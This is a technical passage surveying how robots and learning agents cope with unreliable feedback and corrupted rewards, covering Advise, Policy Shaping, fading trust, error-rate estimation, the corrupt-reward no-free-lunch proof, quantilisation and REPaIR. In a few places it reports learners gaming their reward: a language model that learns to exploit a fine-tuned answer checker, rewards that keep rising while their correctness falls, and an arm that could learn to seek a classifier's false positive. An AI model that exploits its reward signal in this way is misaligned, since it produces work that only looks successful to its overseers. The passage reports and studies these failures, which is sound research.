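A robot seldom knows its critic's true accuracy $c$, so it has to use an assumed value $\hat C$. After $N$ labels on a good action, the logarithm of the odds that the robot gives to the action being good is, on average,

$$N\,(2c-1)\,\ln\frac{\hat C}{1-\hat C}$$

If the assumed accuracy $\hat C$ is above 0.5, the sign of this expression depends only on the true accuracy. The assumed value determines how quickly the robot becomes certain, but it cannot make a misleading critic useful.

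Suppose the true accuracy is 0.3 but the robot assumes 0.8. Ten labels on a good action will include three "right" and seven "wrong" on average, so $\Delta = -4$, and the robot calculates a 0.4% probability that the action is good. With the correct accuracy of 0.3, it would calculate 97% from the same labels.

Assuming too low an accuracy wastes feedback. If the true accuracy is 0.8 and the robot assumes 0.55, it needs 21 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to reach the certainty that a lead of three should give. Building a lead of 21 takes about 35 labels on average, compared with five for a lead of three. Assuming too high an accuracy makes the robot overconfident. If the true accuracy is 0.55 and the robot assumes 0.8, it will be 98% sure that any action with a lead of three "right" labels is good, although only 65% of such actions will be.

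Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with feedback on half of all actions and a true feedback accuracy of 0.8. They ran it with assumed accuracies of 0.55, 0.8 and 1.0. As expected, assuming 0.55 gave results close to learning without feedback. But in both games, assuming 1.0 led to faster learning than assuming the true value.

The reason is probably that the games gave the learner many chances to correct its mistakes. With an assumed accuracy of 1.0, the learner follows whichever action has the best record so far. If a false "wrong" makes it abandon the best action, it tries the others. Those mostly receive "wrong" labels too, so their records soon fall below the best action's. If a false "right" leads it to repeat a bad action, most of the labels that follow are "wrong". Excessive trust then keeps the learner from trying actions that the teacher has already ruled out, and does little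 lasting harm. When 80% of labels are correct, the majority verdict on an action is wrong 20% of the time after one label, 10% after three and 2% after nine.

None of this helps if feedback is rare. A robot that receives one label per action and trusts it completely will reject one good action in five, with no later label to correct the mistake. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating the critic's accuracy can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is infrequent, but they still recommend overestimating it by as little as possible. That recommendation suits critics whose errors are random and whose accuracy is well above 50%.

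When a sensor's errors are systematic, assuming its correct average accuracy can still mislead the robot. Suppose a camera is right 95% of the time overall but always labels one good move "wrong". After two labels, a robot that assumes 95% accuracy will give the move a 0.3% chance of being good. If it assumed 80%, the chance would still be 6%. A camera that is more accurate on other moves makes this problem worse, because the robot assumes a higher accuracy and gives each false label more weight.

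The hidden cup has a different effect, because the camera returns "wrong" for every move in the blocked squares. Advise compares actions with each other, so these false labels would cancel out if every action received the same number, but the action the robot takes most receives the most. If the robot's own experience favours the best action by a thousand to one, and it assumes an accuracy of 0.8, the labels cancel this preference once that action has about five more of them than each of the others. From then on, the robot takes all the actions about equally often instead of settling on a good one, unless its own certainty grows as fast as the number of false labels.

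### Obeying imperfect advice

A robot that follows advice before acting has less protection. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019), a simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table, moving a cup out of the way as it went. Success earned a reward of 1. Some mistakes, such as picking up an object while already holding another, ended the attempt with a reward of −1, and every other action received −0.01. Another trained program recommended actions, and the researchers varied how often it gave advice, how often the advice was right, and how often the learner obeyed. They call this last parameter obedience, and it sets how much the robot trusts the advice.

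When the learner received advice at a quarter of its steps, advice that was 75% or 80% correct barely helped, while advice that was 95% correct worked almost as well as perfect advice. Giving advice more often made little difference when the advice was correct, and slightly reduced the reward when it was only 75% correct. Perfect advice helped even a learner that followed only a quarter of it.

These results make sense if one bad action can ruin an attempt. Suppose an attempt takes 15 actions, and the robot receives advice on a quarter of them and always obeys it. The robot will take at least one wrongly recommended action in 54% of attempts if the advice is 80% correct, but in only 17% if it is 95% correct. Obeying the less accurate adviser only 25% of the time would also lower the risk to 17%, but the robot would then ignore three-quarters of the good advice.

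The best adviser did worse at the task itself than another program. One program had learned the shorter of two ways to clean the table and earned an average reward of 0.11 per episode. Another had practised both ways and averaged about zero. Learners advised by the second program improved faster and earned more, because it could also help them in situations that the first had rarely visited. Designers who based a robot's trust in each adviser on how well that adviser did the task would therefore have trusted the wrong program more.

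### Why a correct reward may not rescue the robot

*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) tests a method that gives feedback a fixed weight. The learner stores a preference for each action and chooses actions with higher preferences more often. A "right" label raises the action's preference by 0.1, and a "wrong" label lowers it by 0.1. The learner can also adjust its preferences using a reward, but it does not estimate how accurate the feedback is.

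They simulated a robot sorting objects and another finding its way through a maze, with feedback after every action. They ran 1,000 sessions with each setting. The table shows how many steps were enough for 99% of the successful sessions. "None" means no session succeeded.

| Wrong feedback | Sorting, feedback only | Sorting, with reward | Maze, feedback only | Maze, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
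| 0% | 503 | 503 | 393 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 859 | 871 | 729 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 4,184 | 5,681 | 5,163 |
| 50% | None | None | None | None |

When random errors affect good and bad actions equally, the $1/J^2$ rule predicts about 1.6 times as many steps with 10% errors and about 6.3 times as many with 30% errors. The actual increases were larger, at about twice as many steps and 8 to 14 times as many, but these figures are for the slowest sessions.

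At 50% errors the labels contain no information, so the robots could not learn from feedback alone. They also failed when the feedback was combined with a correct reward, although the reward by itself was enough to solve the maze in every session. This happened because the weight of the feedback was fixed. The reward changes the preferences only when a result differs from what the robot expected, so its influence shrinks as the robot learns. Each label still moves a preference by 0.1, however much the robot has learned, and at 50% errors these movements are noise. A robot using Advise with an assumed accuracy of 0.5 would have ignored the labels and learned from the reward.

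In another test, combining feedback across states reduced the effect of errors. The teacher also made a gesture for the correct action, and the robot had to learn what each gesture meant. It could then combine feedback from every state in which it had seen the same gesture. With 30% wrong feedback and no reward, this reduced the number of steps from 4,065 to 643 for sorting and from 5,681 to 135 for the maze. The gestures, unlike the feedback, were always correct.

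### From counting labels to training a network

Advise counts the labels for each action in each state, which only works if the robot returns to the same states. A real arm's joint angles almost never repeat exactly. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, therefore train a neural network to estimate $y$, the probability that an action is good, from labels given in similar states. For a "wrong" label, the network's training maximises

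$$y(1-C) + (1-y)C$$

With $C = 0.8$, this value is never below 0.2, even if the network assigns a probability of 1 to the action being good. A few false labels therefore cannot overturn a well-supported estimate. Ordinary training assumes that every label is correct, and its penalty for a prediction that contradicts a label has no upper limit.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-joint arm that had to bring its tip to a target. They compared it with DQN-TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER+RL that doesn't account for the accuracy of feedback. Because it is impractical to tune a method by repeatedly collecting human feedback, they averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen settings. The table shows how the total reward changed compared with learning without feedback.

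| Correct feedback | Policy Shaping network | DQN-TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% |

Only the first and last figures, +16% and −6%, differ significantly from learning without feedback. The Policy Shaping network had the correct value of $C$ in every test, so knowing the accuracy mainly prevented harm and could not make poor feedback useful. With the best of ten settings for each method, DQN-TAMER did slightly but not significantly better at 60%.

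### Letting trust fade

Many designers reduce the influence of feedback over time instead of estimating its accuracy. In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone multiplied $\beta$ by 0.98 after each episode for several of their methods. They argue that the influence has to fade so that the reward alone eventually determines the best policy. The three best methods all had a fading weight, and the four worst did not. Wei and colleagues limit their network's estimates to a range that starts at 0 to 1 and gradually narrows towards 0.5. Once the range is 0.2 to 0.8, an estimate of 0.98 counts as 0.8.

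Fading has an advantage over a fixed accuracy setting, since it eventually removes systematic errors as well as random ones, and the designer needn't know where they are. But it removes correct feedback at the same rate. It also has to finish before training ends. With a factor of 0.98, feedback still has 45% of its original weight after the 40 episodes of the cup task, so a bad critic would influence the robot throughout. A factor of 0.9 leaves 1.5% by the end, but a good critic would lose almost two-thirds of its influence in the first ten episodes, when the robot needs it most.

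Methods that fade out feedback need to do so more slowly in longer tasks. Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars and 33,360 states, and trained for 50,000 episodes. With the fading rates from the smaller game, reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing had almost no effect, because their influence faded before the learner had made much use of it. Advise has no fading rate to adjust and still improved learning, though it was again given the correct accuracy of the feedback.

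The best time for feedback can depend on the robot. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in which simulated robot arms learned to reach targets. When a move took the hand further from the target, a teacher could make the arm undo it and try another. For an arm with four moving joints, very frequent correction helped most in the first half of training but made the final result worse. For an arm with two moving joints, frequent correction did harm at first and helped later, and the best schedule began with no checks and ended with the teacher checking 99% of moves. These experiments varied how often the teacher intervened, not how much the robot trusted the teacher, but they suggest that always lowering the weight on feedback as training goes on would suit some robots and hold back others.

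Knox and Stone later linked the weight to the teacher's activity. Their program records how recently a person has trained the robot in each part of the state space. The influence of $\hat H$ rises in parts with recent training and fades elsewhere, so a teacher can step in at any time without affecting unrelated behaviour. Learners that used this system earned more reward than those without a teacher, but each condition had only three training runs, and one of the researchers was the teacher. The system also can't check the teacher's judgement, so someone who repeatedly gives false feedback in one part of the state space will have the most influence there.

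Fading can also come too late, because the robot may have almost stopped exploring by the time the feedback has lost its weight. If it has never tried the actions that a bad critic discouraged, its table contains no evidence in their favour, and it may keep avoiding them. A schedule helps most if good feedback arrives early and bad feedback late. If both arrive together, the robot needs evidence to tell them apart. Griffith and colleagues proposed estimating $C$ while the person teaches, and REPaIR, the method that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested on the cup task, uses the reward to decide which feedback to trust.

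## Why can the robot not know the error rate in advance?

A designer who knew how often a critic was wrong could choose the right trust setting before training began. Checking a small sample of the critic's verdicts beforehand gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, and even an exact figure may no longer hold once the robot has learned new behaviour. A robot that has only the feedback cannot work out the error rate without assuming something about the errors.

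### Checking a sample of verdicts

If an engineer checks 50 of the cup camera's labels and finds 5 wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. With a method such as Policy Shaping, each "right" label multiplies the odds that an action is good by about 30 if the error rate is 3%, but by less than 4 if it is 22%.

If the engineer finds no errors in 50 verdicts, the true error rate could still be about 6%. A camera with that rate would show no errors in such a check about once in 22 attempts. It would give about 38 false verdicts if the robot used all 640 actions that its 40 episodes allow. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, the engineer would have to check about 860 verdicts, more than the robot receives in its whole training.

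These figures assume independent errors. Failures that last for several steps make each checked verdict less informative, and a check can miss a systematic error. If the camera is always wrong about one of the 80 state-action pairs, perhaps the last move before the grasp, and right about the rest, a check of 50 verdicts drawn uniformly at random from all the pairs will miss the fault 53% of the time.

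Checking the feedback also requires knowing the right answers. The engineer can look at the table and see where the cup is, but the robot cannot. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out that the robot has no correct feedback to compare against until it has learned the value of its actions, and by then it no longer needs to correct the feedback.

People who supply the answers make mistakes too. If a camera is wrong 2% of the time and the person checking it is wrong 5% of the time, independently, they will disagree on 6.8% of verdicts. If the person's answers are treated as correct, the camera's error rate will appear more than three times as high as it is. Even widely used answer keys contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, are faulty.

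The robot's other sensors may not help either. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tested whether joint readings or camera images could reveal false successes among simulated attempts that a robot's success detector had marked as successful. The joint readings contained a usable signal, but it depended on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand. These differences were measurable only because the simulator had no noise, and a real robot's sensors could not resolve them.

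### The same camera with a different error rate

Even a correct measurement can go out of date, because the overall error rate of a critic with systematic errors depends on what the robot does. If $e(s,a)$ is the critic's error rate for action $a$ in state $s$, its overall error rate under the policy $\pi$ is

$$E(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,e(s,a)$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of steps in which the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training changes these shares, so it can change $E$ even if every $e(s,a)$ stays the same.

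For example, the cup camera might be wrong 2% of the time when its view is open and 60% of the time when the gripper blocks it. In a trial run, the robot wanders over the grid and the gripper rarely blocks the view. After training, the robot goes straight to the cup and spends much more time there.

| | Trial run | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts given while the gripper blocks the view | 5% | 40% |
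| False verdicts in open view, as a share of all verdicts | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| False verdicts in blocked view, as a share of all verdicts | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Overall error rate | 4.9% | 25.2% |

The sensor is the same in both columns. The engineer measured the 4.9% correctly, but that figure applies to the camera under a policy that the robot no longer follows.

Measuring the two situations separately would be better, but the trial run contains little data on blocked views, which will matter most after training. If the engineer checks 200 verdicts, only about 10 will come from blocked views. If 6 of those 10 are wrong, the confidence interval for the error rate with blocked views is 26% to 88%, so the overall error rate after training could be anywhere from 12% to 36%. This range also assumes that the engineer can predict that 40% of views will be blocked, which depends on a route the robot has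 not learned yet.

The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues shows the same effect in a learned reward model. Opening the wrong drawer accounted for about 17% of the robot's failures before training and about 34% after. Robometer's scores barely separated this mistake from success. Even if its accuracy on each kind of attempt stayed the same, this increase alone would lower its chance of scoring a random success above a random failure from 85% to about 78%.

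Robots can also reach situations that nobody tested. *ConRFT* (2025), which trains real robot arms with a classifier that recognises success, lists this problem among its limitations. The classifier learns from examples collected beforehand, but an exploring robot reaches states unlike those examples. The arm might find a position that triggers a false positive and learn to go there instead of doing the task.

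### Measurements from language models

A checker's error rate also depends on the quality of the learner's work. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), language models judged answers from 15 other models. The judges caught a smaller share of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them, presumably because its mistakes were more plausible. Gupta and Joshi cite a fall in that share from 68% to 17%.

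*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with programs that check mathematics answers against an answer key. The programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and a larger share when stronger models wrote the answers. Stronger models could solve more complicated problems, whose answers were harder to match by fixed rules.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model to check answers that the rules had rejected and accept the correct ones. On a fixed set of answers, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and it was also right more often when it accepted an answer. But a model trained with the fine-tuned checker learned to exploit it. That model's best average score on mathematics tests was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a model trained with the original checker, so an engineer who had compared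 the checkers on the fixed set before training would have chosen the worse one.

The dependence is strongest when a model produces its own reward. In one such method, the model answers each question several times and treats its most common answer as correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards of this kind help at first and then make the model worse. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

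Most of these measurements come from fixed sets of answers, not from training, so Gupta and Joshi treat the claim that training makes ordinary answer-key checkers less accurate as partly a hypothesis. Egashira and colleagues did see this happen, with errors they had introduced themselves. But in one study in the review, the number of wrong programs that passed a set of incomplete programming tests did not rise during training, even after 800 steps.

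Luo and colleagues suggest testing a reward model on attempts by the policy it is about to train. A person or a simulator labels one batch of 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a full training run. The labels show whether a known mistake scores higher than the behaviour it could replace. This test correctly predicted whether training would encourage the mistake in all nine of their studies, though they made two of the predictions only afterwards. It doesn't give the eventual error rate, and it can't cover a mistake that the untrained robot never makes.

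### Teachers and rooms that change

When the teacher is a person, $e(s,a)$ itself can change. Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that less of it is positive. If a tired teacher stops praising good actions, a robot that treats silence as disapproval will receive more false negatives.

Teachers can also improve, though the improvement may not last. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), beginners gave better demonstrations while a program guided them, but kept little of the skill once the guidance stopped. A teacher's accuracy measured during guided practice could therefore be higher than in the real session.

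Some teachers' performance changes little as they teach. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) compared people's performance in the first and second halves of its experiments and found little change. It also found no significant change in how mentally demanding or frustrating the teaching was for them. Everyone had practised with the robots before the main experiments, and they may have improved fastest during that practice.

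A camera's error rates change when somebody moves a lamp or the sun starts to shine through the window. An engineer who knew every $e(s,a)$ could calculate the effect of a new policy, but measurements made under the old lighting give no information about the error rates under the new lighting.

Repeated checks can catch large changes in the error rate. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the learner's own output at the start and end of training. But detecting a small change requires checking many verdicts. An engineer would need to check about 430 each time to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 5% to 10%.

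### Correct answers marked wrong

A checker can also have a high error rate for a long time because nobody audits it. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined Prime Verifier, a widely used program that compares mathematics answers with an answer key. They had a language model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and collected the 226,000 correctly formatted answers that the program rejected.

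Two other language models judged the rejected answers again. Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it, and found 87,000 correct answers, or 38.5% of the rejections. They checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found that one was wrong.

The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the program rejects, which is different from the 38.5%. The model wrote about a million answers. Even if every answer the program accepted was correct, it rejected at least about 10% of the correct ones. The true figure may be higher, because the audit did not count correct answers that either of its two judges missed.

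Nobody could have found these errors from a training log, because a rejected correct answer and a wrong answer both receive a reward of 0. Many of the rejected answers differed from the answer key only in wording, formatting or notation, such as using an inequality where the key had an interval.

The problem was worse when Xu and colleagues used the program to train two models on 5,000 difficult questions. About 20% of all answers the models wrote during training were correct but rejected, so the false negative rate must have been at least 20%. Early in training, the program rejected every answer to half of the questions, while the language-model judges did so for only 35%. GRPO cannot improve a model using a question whose answers all receive the same reward, so the errors made many questions useless early in training, when the models had the most to learn.

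By the end of training, about half the questions had produced at least one false negative. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models were trying out formats the program did not recognise. But the number of such questions can only go up, so it does not show that the error rate rose.

The audit was possible because there was an answer key and other models could interpret it. A robot in somebody's kitchen usually has no answer key.

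### Two critics that give the same feedback

A robot without the correct answers cannot infer a critic's accuracy from how often its verdicts agree with each other. Verdicts that agree 99% of the time seem more trustworthy than contradictory ones, but they show only that the critic is consistent, and it could be consistently wrong.

Suppose a robot can move forward or back, and a cup is either ahead or behind. The cup could be ahead with a critic that is right 80% of the time, or behind with a critic that is wrong 80% of the time.

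| Robot's move | Positive feedback if the cup is ahead and the critic is 80% right | Positive feedback if the cup is behind and the critic is 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 80% | 80% |
| Back | 20% | 20% |

In the second case, moving forward is a mistake, but the critic approves of it 80% of the time because it misjudges 80% of moves. Every possible sequence of verdicts, $D$, is therefore equally likely in both cases. By Bayes' rule, the feedback leaves the odds between them exactly where they started:

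$$\frac{P(\text{ahead},\,C=0.8\mid D)}{P(\text{behind},\,C=0.2\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{ahead},\,C=0.8)}{P(\text{behind},\,C=0.2)}$$

A million verdicts would show that the error rate is either 20% or 80%, but not which.

It is usually safe to assume that a critic is right more often than not. If its errors are random, this assumption rules out the second case. It does not help with systematic errors, which can occur even when overall accuracy is high. If the robot always receives "wrong" for a particular move in one square, the move may be bad, or it may be good but the arm is hiding the cup.

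Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a related result about people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A robot that watches someone act cannot uniquely separate what the person wants from how well they pursue it. Someone who keeps pushing a cup away may want it gone, or may be trying, very badly, to bring it closer. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some simple explanations are badly wrong. The robot therefore needs some assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their goals that it cannot learn from observation.

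### A proof with a mirrored world

Everitt and colleagues proved the same kind of result for rewards. In their model, the corrupt reward MDP, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which the robot never sees. The robot observes only the output of the state's corruption function, $\Gamma_s$:

$$\hat R(s) = \Gamma_s(\dot R(s))$$

They measure failure by regret, which is the true reward the best policy would have collected minus the true reward the robot collected in the same world. Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when the robot cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. In that case, every learning method's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible method.

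The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

1. Take any world with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption functions $\Gamma_s$. In its mirror image, the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$, so the best states become the worst. The mirrored corruption function is $\Gamma_s^-(x) = \Gamma_s(1-x)$.
2. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, because the two reversals cancel: $\Gamma_s^-(1-\dot R(s)) = \Gamma_s(\dot R(s))$.
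3. A robot that observes the same things behaves in the same way. At each step, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If it collects a total of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it collects $t-G$ in the mirror image.
4. Let $M$ be the most that any policy could collect in the first world, and $m$ the least. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror image is then $t-m$.
5. The robot's regret is $M-G$ in the first world and $(t-m)-(t-G) = G-m$ in the mirror image. These add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more.

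$M-m$ is the regret of the worst possible policy in the first world, so choosing the world where this gap is largest completes the proof.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with their household robot. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 both for standing in the shower and for baking cakes. In one possible world, baking is truly worth 1 and the shower 0, while in another the values are reversed. A robot that bakes for 70 of 100 steps and stands in the shower for the other 30 has a regret of 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. If it divides its time equally, it has a regret of 50 in both, and no strategy can guarantee less.

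The researchers call the result unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. In practice, the theorem shows that the designer has to supply this connection, because a learning algorithm cannot.

### Two corrupt states are enough

Everitt and colleagues tested whether the problem disappears when nearly all the rewards are correct. They assumed favourable conditions: the robot can reach every state and stay there for any length of time, many states have high true rewards, and the robot knows that only a few states can be corrupt.

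They considered two Bayesian learners, which start with a probability for each possible world and update those probabilities as they observe rewards. One tries to maximise the observed reward, while the other is more cautious and treats it only as evidence about the true reward. In the worst case, both do almost as badly as possible, even when only two states are corrupt.

Imagine ten rooms whose observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After visiting them all, the cautious learner settles in the room it considers most likely to be the best, for example the one that shows 1.0. But the same readings could occur if the sensors in two rooms were wrong and the true rewards of the 0.1 and 1.0 rooms were swapped. The learner would then lose 0.9 at every step.

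More visits will not help, because each room gives the same reading every time. Distrusting readings of 1.0 will not help either, because if the learner preferred the room that shows 0.9, that room would be one of the two corrupt ones in another possible world. With $n$ rooms, the loss per step is $1-1/n$, or 0.99 for a hundred rooms.

This worst-case result shows that assuming only a few states are corrupt is not enough to guarantee good performance. A Bayesian learner with accurate starting probabilities still does as well on average as any learner could.

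Everitt and colleagues found that choosing at random can limit the damage. Instead of settling in the room that looks best, the robot picks one at random from all those whose observed reward is above a threshold. They call this quantilisation. If at most $q$ of the $n$ states are corrupt and the other favourable conditions hold, a suitable threshold limits the long-run loss per step to

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

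If two rooms in a hundred are corrupt, the loss is at most 0.26 instead of 0.99. But if a quarter of the states were corrupt, the limit would be 0.75. The gripper fully blocked that share of states in early tests of the cup task. The method also needs many good states to choose from, but the cup task has only one square where a grasp can succeed.

### Assumptions that make the errors learnable

Everitt and colleagues reject the alternative of assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because this assumption fails in all their examples, including the short-circuited sensor in the shower. They do find conditions under which the robot can learn the true rewards, for instance if it can also observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe.

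Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, make an assumption about the pattern of errors. They suppose that the true reward changes gradually from one state to the next, while corrupt rewards stand out as spikes. The designer supplies a distance $d(x,y)$ between states, and the true reward must satisfy

$$|R(x)-R(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

Two neighbouring squares at a distance of 1 can therefore differ by at most 1 in true reward. The designer also assumes that every corrupt state breaks this rule more seriously than any correct one.

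The algorithm ranks the states by how many other states each one conflicts with. Starting with the state that has the most conflicts, it marks each state as corrupt and removes it from the comparison, stopping when it reaches one that has no conflicts with those that remain. It replaces the observed reward of each corrupt state with the lowest value that the neighbouring rewards allow.

Mancuso and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid. The true reward was 10 at the goal in one corner and fell gradually to 6 along the far edges. Two other corners falsely showed 11. The squares next to them showed 6 and 7, so both corners broke the rule. Since a neighbouring square showed 7, the true reward there had to be at least 7 − 1 = 6, which was its actual value.

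A standard learning program that treated the observed rewards as true went straight to a false corner and collected a true reward of 48 per episode. With the detection algorithm it collected 64, the best possible score, after 57,000 episodes. A program given the true rewards needed about 31,000. In a second layout, two more corrupt squares lay in the robot's way. The theoretical guarantee no longer applied, because it requires a best route that avoids every corrupt state, but the program still reached 64.

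The method depends on knowing the right distance in advance, which would be difficult in the cup task. A grasp there earns a large reward in only one square, so the real success is itself a spike. If the distance between squares is small, the algorithm would mark the cup as an error, but a distance large enough to allow the cup would also let it accept a false success in any other square. Slow camera drift would also be hard to detect, since it changes neighbouring readings by similar amounts.

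### Are real errors arbitrary?

An engineer could object that this argument takes the worst case too seriously. The no-free-lunch theorem allows for a camera that reverses every reading in a carefully chosen pattern, but real cameras fail in more ordinary ways, for example when one object hides another. Teachers are mostly right, and their mistakes usually have a reason, such as a joint limit they don't know about.

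The objection is correct, and the theorem doesn't contradict it. Knowing how cameras fail rules out most possible corruption functions, and a robot with this knowledge can learn a great deal. But the knowledge comes from engineers who have studied cameras, not from the feedback. Two robots could receive "wrong" ten times for the same move, one assuming random errors and the other assuming that its arm blocks the view. The first would conclude that the move is bad, while the second would conclude nothing. The feedback alone cannot show which assumption is right.

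Knowing what causes the errors is also not enough to know their rate. The engineer in the earlier example knew that the gripper could block the camera but could not tell whether the trained robot would face an error rate of 12% or 36%.

Errors can also do harm without following a malicious pattern, because learning draws the robot towards false rewards. Suppose only one of a hundred rooms is truly worth 1.0, and the sensors in two other rooms, picked at random, are stuck at 1.0. Only 2% of the readings are false, but a robot that looks for the highest reading will find three rooms that seem equally good. If it picks one at random, it will be wrong two times out of three.

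Kessler Faulkner and colleagues accept that the robot needs some outside information, and cite the theorem by Everitt and colleagues as the reason. In the cup task, that information comes from the reward, which they assume is correct even when the feedback is wrong.

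## Can a trusted reward show which feedback is wrong?

The reward in the cup task scores whole episodes. An episode that ends with the cup in the gripper counts as good, whatever feedback the camera gave during it. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues use this reward to check individual labels in a method called REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources). A move that has been part of a very successful episode was probably not a serious mistake, so a "wrong" label on it is suspect. A "right" label is suspect if the move has only appeared in poor episodes.

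### From returns to trust

REPaIR is a filter between the critic and the learning method. At the end of every episode it does the following for each combination of state, action and label in that episode:

1. It compares the episode's return with the best return stored for that combination, and stores the higher of the two.
2. It scales the stored return to a number $x$ between 0 and 1, where 0 is the lowest entry in the whole table and 1 is the highest.
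3. It sets the trust in the label to $x$ if the label was "right" and to $1-x$ if it was "wrong".
4. It keeps the label if the trust is at or above an upper threshold, reverses it if the trust is at or below a lower threshold, and otherwise discards it.

The scaling in the second step is

$$x = \frac{R_{\max}(s,a,f)-\min R_{\max}}{\max R_{\max}-\min R_{\max}}$$

where $R_{\max}(s,a,f)$ is the best return stored for action $a$ in state $s$ with label $f$. REPaIR uses the best return because an average would count later mistakes against a good move. A robot may move correctly three times and then close its gripper in the wrong place, and those three moves will look bad only until they appear in a successful episode.

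For example, the stored returns in a longer task might run from −26 to 96, and the best return for a particular move might be 70. Then $x$ is (70 + 26)/(96 + 26), or 0.79. The robot assigns a trust of 0.79 to a "right" label on this move and 0.21 to a "wrong" label.

The next step depends on the thresholds. With Policy Shaping, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used 0.05 and 0.35 in simulation, but 0.0 and 0.95 on the robot arm. In the example, the simulation thresholds keep the "right" label and discard the "wrong" one, while the robot thresholds discard both.

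| Scaled best return $x$ | "Right" (simulation) | "Wrong" (simulation) | "Right" (robot) | "Wrong" (robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | Reversed | Kept | Reversed |
| 0.97 | Kept | Reversed | Kept | Discarded |
| 0.79 | Kept | Discarded | Discarded | Discarded |
| 0.5 | Kept | Kept | Discarded | Discarded |
| 0.2 | Discarded | Kept | Discarded | Discarded |
| 0 | Reversed | Kept | Reversed | Kept |

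In the top and bottom rows, both labels lead to the same result, so the critic has no influence. The robot is told to repeat its best episode and avoid its worst. The critic matters most in the middle of the scale, where the robot thresholds discard everything.

In the cup task, a successful episode has a return of at least 85, because the robot can make at most 15 moves before the grasp. A failed episode has a return of −10 or less. If the stored returns run from −26 to 96, a "right" label passes the robot thresholds only if the move has been part of a successful episode of ten moves or fewer.

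REPaIR is well suited to the hidden-cup example. Suppose the robot's best trip so far happens to cross the blocked squares. The camera labeled those moves "wrong", and REPaIR reverses the labels. Q-learning would eventually learn the route's value too, but it moves the reward back one step per trip, whereas REPaIR corrects the labels for the whole route at once.

### Sorting objects with an unreliable critic

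Kessler Faulkner and colleagues ran most of their tests in simulation. The learner had to move four of 16 objects into one bin and two into another, one at a time, and then end the task. Ending it correctly earned a reward of 100, ending it at any other point gave −10, and every other action gave −1, so the best possible return was 94.

The critic's errors were all systematic, because it was always right in some states and always wrong in the others. The researchers chose the states at random and varied the share with correct feedback from 0 to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points.

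They added REPaIR to three learning methods: control sharing, action biasing and Policy Shaping. With REPaIR, they always set trust to 0.8. Without it, they tried ten trust settings for each method, from almost complete distrust to almost complete trust. They averaged 30 runs of 100 episodes and compared the total reward. The table shows how many of the ten settings REPaIR significantly beat, and how many significantly beat REPaIR.

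| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 beaten, 2 better | 7 beaten, 2 better | 5 beaten, 4 better |
| 20% | 7 beaten, 2 better | 7 beaten, 1 better | 6 beaten, 0 better |
| 40% | 8 beaten, 0 better | 10 beaten, 0 better | 10 beaten, 0 better |
| 60% | 0 beaten, 4 better | 3 beaten, 4 better | 5 beaten, 3 better |
| 80% | 0 beaten, 4 better | 3 beaten, 3 better | 5 beaten, 2 better |
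| 100% | 3 beaten, 5 better | 1 beaten, 6 better | 6 beaten, 3 better |

The paper reports that REPaIR matched or exceeded the original methods in 83% of cases for control sharing, 83% for action biasing and 100% for Policy Shaping. The cases are the six rows of the table, so 83% means five rows. A row counts as a success if REPaIR beat, or did not differ significantly from, more than half of the ten settings. Control sharing with 60% correct states counts as a success, although REPaIR beat none of the settings there and did worse than four.

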